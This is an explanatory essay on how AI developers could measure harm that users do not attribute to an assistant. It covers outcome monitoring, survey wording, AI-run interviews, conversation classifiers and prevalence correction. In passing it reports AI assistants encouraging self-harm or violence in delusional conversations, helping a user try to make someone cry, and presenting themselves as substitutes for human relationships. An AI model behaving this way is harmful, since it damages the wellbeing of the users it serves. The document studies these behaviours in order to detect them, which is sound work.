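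Larger reviews find smaller benefits, though they mostly measure average symptoms instead of the share of clients who deteriorate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 randomised trials with 13,807 patients. Monitoring improved outcomes by 0.14 standard deviations, so the average monitored patient did better than about 56% of patients in the comparison groups. The effect was 0.29 for patients who were not on track. The trials of the OQ system alone showed an effect of only 0.08, which could be due to chance.

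*Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven meta-analyses. One of them, a Cochrane review of 12 studies, found no significant overall benefit from progress feedback. *Depression follow up monitoring with the PHQ 9* describes a trial in British general practice in which patients with newly diagnosed depression were meant to fill in a nine-question scale soon after diagnosis and again a few weeks later. The monitoring didn't reduce their depression. Two scores so close together show a doctor little about how a patient is progressing, so this was a weaker intervention than the OQ system.

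Even the positive results may overstate the benefit. Rognstad and colleagues note that many trials used the same questionnaire to guide the therapy and to judge whether it had worked. If clients and therapists keep discussing a score, the score may improve more than the client's life does.

But alarms can only help if therapists pay attention to them. De Jong and colleagues cite trials in which up to half of the clinicians didn't use the feedback in their decisions, and one in which a third never opened a report. They also found signs that an alarm without advice on what to do can be demoralising, and that feedback may harm some patients with very severe disorders.

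The evidence that questionnaires detect deterioration is therefore stronger than the evidence that alerting therapists prevents it. A developer that wants to know how much harm its assistant does mainly needs to detect deterioration, because it could count the users who are getting worse even if it had no good way yet to help them.

### Tracking the users of an assistant

The developer of the statistics tutor could invite a random sample of new users to take part on their first day. It shouldn't rely on volunteers who respond to a banner months later, because by then students who did badly may have left. It would also need permission to link each person's results over time, and a way to contact people who stop using the tutor.

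The measure should be a short test of new problems that students solve without the tutor. Asking students how much they have learned would be easier but could miss the harm, since the student who followed every solution would have said she was learning a lot. Therapy clients often answer a questionnaire every week, but testing a tutor's students every four weeks is probably enough, because statistics takes time to learn and students would dislike a weekly exam.

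The table shows how this might have worked for her, with invented scores out of 20.

| Week | Expected score | Alarm if below | Her score | Her thumbs ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | 8 | None yet |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 9 | Up |
| 8 | 12 | 9 | 8 | Up |
| 12 | 14 | 11 | 8 | Up |

The alarm goes off in week 8, about three months before her exam. Her score has hardly changed since the start, so a system that checked only for falling scores would have missed her. For a learner, the harm is often a lack of progress, which can be detected only by comparing her results with the progress expected.

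The choice of expected course is therefore very important. If the developer calculates it from its own users and the tutor teaches all of them badly, the expected score in week 8 might be 8, and the student would look normal. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health*, which describes how to set up such a system, recommends basing alarms on the bottom end of the range of clients' progress. If a developer set the alarm at the lowest 10% and recalculated it every term, about 10% of students would trigger it however good or bad the tutor was. The developer has to keep the expected course fixed to see whether the tutor is getting worse, and it needs results from similar students who learned in some other way to see whether the tutor was bad from the beginning.

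The developer must also decide who receives the alarm, since there is no therapist. The tutor could respond automatically by asking for an attempt before it shows a solution. The developer could also tell the student, but the OQ studies suggest some care. More clients improved when both they and their therapist saw the results than when only the therapist did, but more also deteriorated. These differences could be due to chance. Still, a student who already suspects she is bad at statistics could easily take a graph of her poor progress as proof. If it were true, a message such as "students who try the problem first usually do better in this test" would give her something to change.

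The developer could ask people who use an assistant for emotional support to fill out a short questionnaire about their mood and daily life, perhaps once a month. The developer would need a plan for answers that suggest someone is in danger, including a way to reach human help quickly.

### Dropout

People who are doing badly may leave before anyone measures them again. At the counselling centre that Hatfield and colleagues studied, more than 7,000 clients came over five years, but only 4,253 had two scores. Some of the rest may have needed only one visit, and some may have left because the therapy wasn't helping, but the scores don't show who left for which reason.

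Suppose 1,000 students start using the tutor and 600 take the final test, of whom 60 (10%) are far below their expected score. If the developer ignores the missing 400, it will report a rate of 10%. If 30% of the missing students are also far below their expected score, there are another 120 cases, and the true rate is 18%. If the developer assumes nothing about the missing students, it can only say that the rate is between 6% and 46%.

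The developer can narrow this range by choosing 100 of the missing students at random and trying hard to reach them, for example with repeated invitations and payment for taking the test. The developer would learn much more from finding that 30 of those 100 were far behind than from another 1,000 tests of people who still use the tutor every day. The statistics student would probably be among the missing, because she dropped the subject.

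### Natural ups and downs

People's mood and performance vary for many reasons unrelated to an assistant. *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* notes a similar problem in therapy, where it is hard to separate the effects of treatment from the course of the illness, and some patients who get worse might have deteriorated further without help.

Chance alone would produce many apparent cases of worsening in a large product. With the 95% limit in the formula above, about 2.5% of people whose true condition hasn't changed will seem to have reliably worsened between two measurements. Among 100,000 stable users, that is about 2,500 people, and more will exceed the limit at some point if the developer keeps measuring them.

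The opposite error, judging an assistant too favorably, is also common. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. An emotional support assistant could therefore look helpful when it has had no effect, or harmless when it has slowed people's recovery.

Alarms also go off for many people who don't end up worse. In the OQ studies, even when therapists never saw the alarms, only 20% of the clients flagged as at risk had deteriorated by the end. Many of these clients were still doing poorly, since only 22% had clearly improved, but a developer that counted every alarm as a harmed user would count far too many. Another therapy system, the Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS), classified between 36% and 75% of clients as at risk in its trials, which is too many for an alarm to help much in identifying who needs attention.

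### People who were already declining

Someone may start talking to an assistant every night because their marriage is ending, and then become more depressed over the next few months. The scores would show a heavy user getting worse, but the divorce might explain all of it. Students who sign up for a tutor after failing a midterm are already more likely to fail the final exam. Lambert and Shimokawa make the same point about clients who are already getting worse when they enter therapy.

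A baseline score doesn't solve this problem, because two people with the same score on the first day can be changing in opposite ways, one improving and the other declining. Several scores from before they started using the assistant would help. A school might have these, such as earlier marks, but a developer rarely will. To find out how much of the decline the assistant caused, the developer would have to compare similar groups, ideally by randomly assigning people to different versions.

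### Burden and honesty

Therapy clients can fill in a form in the waiting room, but an assistant's users may close the window without answering. PCOMS measures a client's mental health with four questions, which would be far easier to fit into a chat than the OQ-45. Shorter scales usually give noisier scores, but this matters less when the developer is studying a group than when it is warning one person.

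Most users would never need to answer any questions. If about 5% of users deteriorate, complete results from roughly 1,800 randomly chosen people would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. A developer with millions of users could survey a different few thousand each month. It would need larger samples to study small groups of users or to compare two versions that differ only slightly.

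People don't always answer honestly either. Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists* reports that in the survey of 547 therapy clients, the most common lie, which 54% had told, was about how bad they felt. Clients may be more open in a questionnaire that their therapist never sees, but someone who feels ashamed could still understate a problem. A statistics test avoids this problem, but students can paste the questions into the tutor. The developer should tell students that the result doesn't affect their marks, and could hold some of the tests in a classroom and compare those results with the others.

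A scale can also miss the harm that matters most to the person. *Deterioration in mental health* discusses forms of worsening beyond changes in questionnaire scores, including loss of motivation or hope. The statistics student might score 8 out of 20 both before and after using the tutor, yet decide in between to give up a subject she had wanted to study for years. The developer would learn this only if it also asked whether she was still taking statistics.

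## Asking users what happened without asking whom they blame

A survey can reveal that a student has given up statistics, which a statistics test can't. The developer can find this out by asking "Are you still taking statistics?" but not by asking "Has the AI tutor harmed you?", because she doesn't think it has. The first is an outcome-first question, where the developer asks what happened to a person before, or without, asking what caused it.

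The survey answers don't show what the tutor caused, so the developer has to work that out afterwards. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 students use a tutor that gives them solutions, 2,000 similar students use one that asks them to try first, and all of them answer a survey after the exam.

| | Tutor that gives solutions | Tutor that asks for an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Students who failed or dropped the subject | 480 (24%) | 360 (18%) |
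| Students who say the tutor harmed them | 24 (1.2%) | 18 (0.9%) |

The two tutors seem about equally harmless from the students' opinions, but the outcomes indicate that giving solutions caused about 120 more students to fail the exam or drop the subject, with a margin of error of about 50. Neither the developer nor the students can tell which of the 480 students those are.

### Open questions and checklists

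*Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey of researchers who had tested these drugs, lists some of the questions they used to find out about side effects. Some asked "How have you been feeling?" or whether the person had noticed any change or new complaint. Others asked parents whether their child had experienced "any serious side effect from the drug". To answer that, a parent has to decide what the drug caused. If a mother thinks malaria made her son vomit, she will say no, and the researchers won't hear about the vomiting.

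People usually report more problems when asked specific questions than when asked general ones. *How experiences become data*, a study of two trials of malaria and HIV drugs, found that participants reported problems on a checklist that they hadn't mentioned when asked a general question. In-depth interviews then revealed problems that the checklist had missed.

The extra answers may still be useful, even though they didn't change which events the trial staff attributed to the drugs. Staff were judging one patient at a time, and according to the paper, an event that looks unrelated in each patient may prove to be a drug reaction when researchers pool the data. Nobody can say what caused one person's headache, but if 30% of people taking a drug have headaches and only 15% of a comparable group not taking it do, the drug probably causes about half of the headaches among those who take it, whatever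 the patients and staff believed.

*Using novel Canadian resources to improve medication reconciliation at discharge*, a randomised trial protocol, describes a procedure that an AI developer could copy almost unchanged. About a month after patients leave hospital, an interviewer phones them and asks about any new health problem or change in their condition. The interviewer then asks about particular symptoms, such as a rash or a cough, and when each began in relation to starting, changing or stopping a drug. The interviewer doesn't know which treatment the patient received, so they can't press one group harder than the other.

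No list will cover everything, so it needs a space for other answers. *Patients' views of adverse events in primary and ambulatory care*, a systematic review, concludes that combining fixed answers with free text seems to work best. People should also be able to tick an item without accusing anybody. For example, the Swiss patient survey in *Against the silence* lists "undesirable events", which may or may not have resulted from a mistake.

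A long list could prompt people to report things that are trivial or unrelated to the product. *Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events* gives some idea of how often this happens. Experts reviewed hospital patients' reports and accepted 88% of the 613 from questions about four areas of care and 87% of the 344 from a list of symptoms and conditions. But they accepted only 5 of the 54 from a question about whether patients had gone back to hospital because of complications from their stay, and attributed 25 of the rest to the patient's underlying disease.

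The comparison isn't entirely fair, since patients had probably mentioned the clearest cases when answering the other questions. Still, asking patients to name the cause did not make their reports more reliable.

### Describing the act instead of naming the crime

Crime researchers have found that many victims don't use the legal name for what happened to them. To measure this for rape, researchers ask a woman whether she has experienced specific acts, such as sex under threat of force. They then ask whether she has been raped, or which of several labels fits. *Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Unacknowledged Rape* (Wilson and Miller, 2016) combined 28 studies of 5,917 women whose experiences met the researchers' definition of rape. On average, 60.4% of the women did not call it rape. Some called it "miscommunication" or "bad sex".

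Results from individual studies ranged from 28% to 88%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group. The average also includes women who didn't use the word for reasons other than self-blame. But a survey that asked only "Have you ever been raped?" would have missed more than half of these women.

*The Scope of the Problem* (Deevy and Beals, 2013) describes an experiment that compared two sets of questions among American college women. Detailed questions about behaviour found that 1.7% had been raped in a three-month period, while the more general screening questions from the national crime survey found 0.16%.

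Surveys about fraud show a similar gap. Deevy and Beals cite a FINRA Investor Education Foundation study in which only 4% of American adults said they had been victims of fraud when asked directly, but answers to indirect questions indicated that 11% had put money into a probable fraud and lost it. The US Federal Trade Commission avoids the problem by counting anyone who paid for a government job that never materialised, whether or not they realise it was fraud.

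Researchers can also survey people they already know to be victims. In 2011 a study for AARP, an American organisation for older people, surveyed 723 people from law enforcement lists of fraud victims. According to Deevy and Beals, 44% of those under 55 and 63% of those aged 55 or over denied having lost money to fraud. Among victims of lottery scams, 70% denied it. Some people were on the lists because they had reported the crime themselves, so denial may be more common among victims who never report.

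In 2022 AARP went back to 890 people who had said in an earlier survey that they had paid money in situations that were scams, though the survey hadn't called them that. When AARP asked about scams by name, 81% said they hadn't lost money to one. AARP suggests they hadn't recognised the scam, had forgotten it or were too embarrassed to admit it. A few may also have misread the original question and never been victims.

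AI developers can borrow the wording of these surveys, but the answers won't always be enough to show that an AI caused harm. If someone reports paying for a job that didn't exist, that description establishes the fraud. A few AI harms can be established the same way, as when a lawyer reports filing a document that cited a court case an assistant had made up. But "I used a tutor and failed the exam" describes both students whom the tutor harmed and students who would have failed anyway. For most harms that users blame on themselves, the developer needs a comparison as well as a well-worded question.

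### The title of the survey

Identical questions can get different answers. Beals (2014), in *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization*, asked 3,000 American adults about 20 types of fraud. She randomly assigned them to a survey about crime, a survey about shopping or a neutral one. The surveys differed only in their title, stated purpose and, in the crime and shopping versions, six introductory questions.

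In the crime survey, 24% said someone had defrauded them in the past year, compared with 28% in the neutral survey and 27% in the shopping one. Beals suggests that after answering questions about burglary and assault, people thought of fraud as equally serious. The crime survey lowered the rate by 16 percentage points among people who placed themselves near the top of society, but raised it by 7 points among Black respondents. A survey's title can therefore create an apparent difference between groups or hide a real one.

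Beals warns that the highest rate isn't necessarily the most accurate. But an AI developer has good reasons to avoid a title such as "Harms from AI". People might leave out a failed exam because it doesn't sound like a harm, and the title would attract people who already have a grievance. "Your studies this term" would avoid both problems, although nobody seems to have tested such titles for AI assistants.

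### When people know but won't say

A student who had the tutor write his coursework may know what went wrong but not want to admit it. Deevy and Beals recommend letting people fill in the survey themselves, because people tend to admit more on a form than to an interviewer. They also recommend forgiving wording. In one election survey, fewer people claimed to have voted when they were first told that many people hadn't been able to. A developer could begin a question with "Many students hand in work that an AI tool wrote for them."

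A list experiment gives people more protection. The researcher randomly divides them into two groups and shows each group a list of statements. People say how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I joined a study group this term". The other group sees the same four plus the sensitive one, "I handed in work that AI wrote for me". Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference between their average counts should come from the extra statement:

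estimated share = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages are 1.85 and 1.80, about 5% of people handed in such work. Nobody can tell who they are, except in the rare case where someone says all five statements are true.

The protection makes the estimate much less precise, because people's answers to the harmless statements vary too. With 2,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts:

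margin of error = 1.96 × √(1²/2,000 + 1²/2,000) ≈ 0.06

The list experiment's margin of error is 6 percentage points, so with an estimate of 5%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 11%. A direct question to the same 4,000 people would have a margin of about 0.7 points, if they answered honestly. Reducing the list experiment's margin to 1 point would require about 77,000 people in each group, which a company with millions of users could manage but a university couldn't.

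List experiments help people reveal what they know, but they don't correct a mistaken explanation. If the sensitive statement is "The AI tutor harmed my learning", the student who thinks she is bad at statistics will honestly leave it out of her count. The developer could use "I dropped a subject" instead, but few people are likely to be ashamed enough to lie about that, so asking them directly would be far more efficient.

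### Reaching people who have left

The easiest way to survey an assistant's users is with a banner in the product, but a banner shown for a single day reaches everyone who uses the product daily, about one in seven of those who use it once a week, and nobody who has stopped using it. The Horizon survey had a similar limit, since its figure for recent discrepancies covered only serving sub-postmasters.

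The developer should instead draw a random sample from everyone who used the tutor at least once since the start of term, including those who left after a week. Former users may well be doing worse than current ones, and the survey has to include them whether they left because the tutor was bad or because they had given up the subject.

Researchers cannot reach some former users through their accounts, because those users deleted them or never created one. A survey of the general population, or of all the students at a university, can include these people. It can also include people who never used the tutor, who may be useful for comparison. The drawback is that if only 2% of the population have used a product, researchers must contact about 50 people to find one user.

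Many people won't reply to the survey. Crawford and colleagues' therapy survey had a response rate below 20%, and people who gave up on a tutor months ago may be no more likely to answer an email from it. The invitation might get more replies if it came from the student's university. The developer can compare the usage records of people who replied with those of people who didn't, and give more weight to replies from the kinds of users who rarely responded. But this correction assumes that former users who reply did about as well as similar users who don't. If students who failed are less willing to talk about it, the survey will still underestimate the failures.

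### Memory and mistaken answers

People forget events, especially minor ones. Deevy and Beals describe studies in which researchers asked victims named in police files about crime and found that recall was best for the previous three months. People also tend to remember vivid events as more recent than they were, which inflates the count for a recent period. A landmark such as "since the start of term" works better than "in the past four months" because it gives people a definite starting point. In a repeated survey, the interviewer can remind people what they reported last time and ask only about what has happened since.

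Harms that build up slowly may take longer than three months to appear, so a single survey covering a short period would miss them. Surveying the same people every term would be better than asking them once to recall the past two years.

Mistaken answers are a bigger problem when the event is rare. Deevy and Beals point out that most people in a fraud survey aren't victims, so the only mistake they can make is to report a fraud that didn't happen. Suppose an event has happened to 200 of 10,000 users, and 2% of people tick the wrong box. Then 196 of the 200 report the event correctly, and 196 of the other 9,800 report it by mistake. The survey finds 392 cases, almost twice the true number, and half of them are false.

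Asking for a date and a short description would remove many of these false cases. False cases also matter less when the developer compares two versions of a product, because careless ticking should add about the same number to each.

An unexpectedly high figure can still be right, though. *Surveying Patients Can Help Reduce Occurrences Of Adverse Events In Hospitals* describes a Massachusetts study in which nearly 23% of patients reported a complication during or soon after their stay, while their records showed one for about 11%. Some of the patients may have been wrong, but others probably had problems that began after they went home or that nobody wrote down.

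### Interviews by AI

Until recently, researchers had to choose between surveying thousands of people and interviewing a few dozen in depth, but AI can now interview thousands of people individually. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained but inexperienced person or a small AI model. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from the students. The experiment didn't test whether longer answers reveal more harm.

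Anthropic has used the method on a much larger scale. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a version of Claude that plans an interview around a research goal, talks to each person for 10 to 15 minutes, and helps researchers analyse the transcripts. The company tested it by interviewing 1,250 professionals about how they fitted AI into their work and how they saw its future. The interviews weren't designed to find out whether anyone's work had suffered.

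The test also gives a reason not to rely on people's descriptions of how they use AI. In the interviews, 65% said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks instead of doing the work for them. In a separate analysis of conversations with Claude, only 47% of tasks were collaborative. The samples differed, and people may rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, so this doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their habits. But a student could easily remember practising with the tutor when she had mostly read its solutions.

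In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), the main questions included what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could be *developed* in ways that would go against their vision or values. The last question is about the future, so people could mention harm they had already experienced, but the interviewer didn't ask them about it.

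About 17% of participants raised the loss of thinking skills as a harm of AI, and Anthropic estimates that about half of those had seen it in their own lives or someone else's. Teachers were among the most likely to have seen it. One participant from South Korea had earned excellent grades by memorising AI's answers and described feeling "the most self-reproach" about it. Another had talked to Claude instead of a friend during a difficult period, lost the friend, and called this "a stupid choice".

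These quotations show that people will describe harms they blame on themselves if someone gives them a chance to talk. Neither participant had reported a fault in the product. But both knew that AI had played a part, so they had a reason to mention it in an interview about AI. The statistics student, by contrast, might have spent the whole interview praising her tutor's patience. Anthropic also notes that the participants were active users who had found Claude worth continuing to use, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns.

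An AI interviewer would suit outcome-first questions because it could ask "How did the exam go?" and then follow up on the answer, which a fixed form does badly. The developer should use fixed wording for the opening questions, tell the interviewer not to suggest causes, and keep the same model from one survey to the next. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study with 15 participants, treats its figures for how an AI interviewer behaves as a snapshot of one version. If the developer switched to a model that asked better follow-up questions, harm could appear to rise when nothing had changed for users.

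### Opinion surveys and a survey of wellbeing

Surveys of the general public can reach former users, but most of those about AI ask for opinions. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. More respondents thought chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than thought chatbots help them. But a respondent could hold either view without ever having used a chatbot, and someone who has become lonelier since starting to use one could sincerely answer that they help.

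People's opinions about AI can even mislead a developer about who depends on it. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a survey of 51,993 Americans, 56% of whom worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. About a fifth of the worried people expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. A developer that looked for dependent users among people who worry about dependency would therefore be looking in the wrong group. Predictions about losing AI aren't outcomes either, but they concern the respondent's own life more directly than a general worry does.

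Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) comes closest to an outcome-first survey. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of how they used Claude. Users rated their satisfaction with life, how capable they felt, how well they knew themselves, and their relationships. They could report feeling less capable without blaming Claude.

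Only one of the four measures, feeling capable, fell significantly. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the average fell from 4.21 to 4.12 overall, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. A quarter of that age group reported losing skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over.

This measure could detect self-blame directly. A student who decides that she is bad at statistics will probably rate herself as less capable, even if she never connects this with her tutor. But the drop in ratings doesn't show that Claude caused it. Young people may have felt less capable by September for other reasons, such as a difficult search for work, and there was no comparison group of similar people without Claude. Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey, and those who had stopped using Claude may have been less likely to answer.

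Users may also feel more capable than they are. Huxiu reports that 80% of people interviewed about their skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one, but that 69% of the new skills involved relying on AI. A survey should therefore also ask what people have managed to do without the assistant.

### A specimen questionnaire

About two weeks after exam results come out, the statistics tutor's developer could send the following questions under the title "Your studies this term". The sample should include everyone who has used the tutor since the start of term, including those who have stopped.

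| | Question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which subjects were you taking at the start of term, and are you still taking each of them? | This is easy to answer and finds people who dropped a subject. |
| 2 | What has changed in your studies since the start of term, for better or worse? | People can answer in their own words before a list influences them. |
| 3 | Which of these have happened to you since the start of term? *I did better than expected in an exam; I did worse than expected; I failed an exam; I couldn't start exam problems like ones I had understood at home; I gave up a plan to study something further; something else; none of these.* | Specific events jog people's memories. Including a good outcome makes the list look less like a search for complaints. |
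| 4 | When did each of these happen, and what did it lead to? | Dates show whether the event came after the student began using the tutor. Consequences separate a bad week from a lost year, and details expose careless ticks. |
| 5 | How did you study, and how often did you use each method? *Classes; textbook; friends; private teacher; AI tutor; something else.* | This measures use of the tutor without singling it out. |
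| 6 | When you practised, how often did you try a problem before looking at a solution? | This measures a habit that the tutor may have changed. |
| 7 | What do you think explains how your studies went? *My ability; my effort; the teaching; the exam; the AI tutor; events in my life; something else.* | This measures self-blame. It comes late so that thinking about causes can't affect the earlier answers. |
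| 8 | Whom have you told about any problems? *Nobody; friends or family; a teacher; the developer of a product I used.* | This shows how many people who blamed the tutor went on to report it. |

All students, including those who did well, should answer questions 5 and 6. If only the students who failed describe how they studied, the developer can't tell whether reading solutions is more common among them than among those who passed. For question 7, the software should shuffle the explanations, because people tend to choose options near the top or bottom of a list.

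If students agree, the developer could replace some answers to question 5 with its own usage records, which are more reliable than memory. As a precedent, Anthropic tells participants in its interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude.

The same order of questions would work for other assistants, with a different list of events in question 3. For an assistant that people use for emotional support, the events might include sleeping badly, losing touch with a friend, and stopping a treatment. For one that gives financial advice, they might include missing a payment or selling an investment at a loss.

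Before relying on the results, the developer should test whether people report events it knows happened, as AARP did with fraud victims. With the students' permission, a university could identify 200 who failed an exam and send them the questionnaire along with everyone else. If 150 of those who reply say they failed and 50 don't, the question has a sensitivity of 75% among people who reply, so a reported failure rate of 18% suggests a true rate of about 24%. The developer should run this test separately for each version of the tutor, because students who feel more responsible for failing may be less willing to admit it.

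## Reading conversations for harm the user does not name

Surveys cover only the people who answer them, while developers usually have a record of what their users typed. The statistics student never reported her tutor, but she might have written "Sorry, I'm too stupid for this" after asking for the same explanation three times. Anyone who read that message would have had a reason to check how she was getting on.

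Developers find such messages only if they look for them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigations team at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

To search for self-blame, the developer would choose signals of it, write a coding guide that defines them, and have people label a sample of conversations. It would then measure how often an automatic classifier disagrees with their labels, and use the error rates to estimate how common the signals are.

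### Choosing the signals

| Signal | Invented example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apologising to the assistant | "Sorry, I explained that badly" | Only plausible |
| Calling oneself incapable | "I'm too stupid for this" | A classifier for self-doubt exists, but nobody has tested it against harm |
| Taking the blame for a failed step | "I must have clicked the wrong thing" | Plausible, since people in Khurana's PowerPoint and Excel tasks reacted this way |
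| Trying repeatedly, then leaving | Three versions of one question, then silence | Tested as a sign of failure or dissatisfaction |
| Regretting having followed advice | "I should never have sent it" | Anthropic checked its detector on a handful of real cases |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these as a sign that users blame themselves for harm the assistant caused. The self-doubt classifier is one of 25 that Phang, Lampe and colleagues built at OpenAI with MIT researchers for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Each uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking support. The researchers checked the classifiers against a small set of internal examples. Someone who feels worthless after a divorce could trigger the self-doubt classifier as easily as someone who can't follow a statistics problem.

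*TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults in AI agents, counts rewording a question, repeating it and abruptly changing the subject as signs of dissatisfaction. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, openly frustrated messages were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop. But the study's examples, such as "ur wrong", come from students who blamed ChatGPT. A search for frustration would find these students but miss a student who apologises and leaves.

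For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 100,000 English conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. It found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines as a conversation where the user's goal is unmet, the final answer is incomplete and the user sends no further message. The 79% is partly due to most of the conversations containing a single user message, which left the user no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations the figure was 50%. Users who got what they wanted also stop typing, so silence alone is weak evidence of failure.

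Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. Failures were much rarer. Most were still invisible, but the original users never saw these answers, so they couldn't have complained about them.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether messages reveal what their writers felt, because the users themselves marked the answers they found unsatisfactory. The data covered 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations, and 17.8% of the messages followed a marked answer. The best methods scored about 33% on the researchers' measure, where random guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%. Self-blame may well be harder to detect than dissatisfaction, since people who think the mistake was theirs have less reason to mention it.

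Self-blame is a weak signal on its own, so the developer could look for it near a mistake by the AI. "I must be doing something wrong" is much stronger evidence of harm if the previous answer named a menu option that doesn't exist. A second model could check the answer without seeing the user's reaction, so that the user's self-criticism wouldn't influence the result.

OpenAI has tried something similar. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then consider whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others, and users seemed unable to notice some of the faults. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, while the user grew anxious and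 tied their own worth to getting a reply from her.

Reviewers can also ignore the user's feelings and look only at the assistant's behaviour. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't monitor psychological harm directly, because it depends on the person and may build up over many conversations. Working at Microsoft, they instead detect eight risky behaviours by the assistant, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. For the statistics tutor, the risky behaviour might be giving a full solution before the student has tried the problem. A reviewer can label that from the transcript, whatever the student thinks of her own ability. Counting these cases would show how many students were exposed to the risk, which is useful even though some of them will have learned well.

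### Writing the guide and labelling a sample

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), from a Stanford-led team, is the most detailed public example of the next steps. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots showed signs of delusion. They read samples of the logs and drafted 53 codes, then cut them to 28. Each code had a description and examples of messages that did and didn't fit, with reasons. In three rounds, the researchers labelled messages, compared their labels with a language model's, and revised the codebook where the labels differed.

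They then had a Gemini model label every message and compared its labels with their own on 560 messages. The model matched the majority of the human labellers 78% of the time. It agreed with the humans nearly as well as they agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.57 compared with 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But even people who knew the guide well often disagreed about what a message meant.

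Agreement can be high on average but poor for a single code. Two of the researchers read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal ones but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. This removed the false alarms, but it couldn't show how many such messages the model had missed, because nobody read the messages it hadn't marked.

After suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence after violent messages, a third and 17%. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since one of the paper's charts gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which they *discouraged* violence.

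None of the 28 codes covers self-blame, and the participants or their relatives had already recognised the experience as harmful. Moore and colleagues also had no comparison group of heavy users who were not harmed, so we can't tell which of the patterns they found are warning signs and which are common in any long, affectionate exchange with a chatbot.

A guide for labeling the statistics tutor's conversations should separate whether the student blamed herself for a failure from whether the tutor contributed to it. "I must have misread your steps" would count as self-blame, but "Sorry, one more thing", a joke, or a remark about an unrelated quarrel would not. At least two people should label each conversation without seeing its thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

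### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains real self-blame for a failure. A classifier detects 80% of these conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of the others (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With self-blame | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Without self-blame | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
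| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alerts, about 7%, are correct. Most conversations contain no self-blame, so even a small error rate among them produces more false cases than there are real ones, as happens with rare events in surveys. A developer that reported the share of flagged conversations as the rate of self-blame would get 1.1%, nearly eleven times the true rate.

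This is also why detectors do better in tests than in use. Akpinar and colleagues tested their best detector on responses to prompts they had designed to provoke the eight behaviours. On average across those behaviours, 86% of its alerts were correct. The behaviours are presumably rarer in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of its alerts there would be false unless it also made fewer mistakes.

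### Correcting the estimate

If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, it can work backwards to the true prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that can be written like this:

corrected prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 1% in the example. The result is (1.079% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct.

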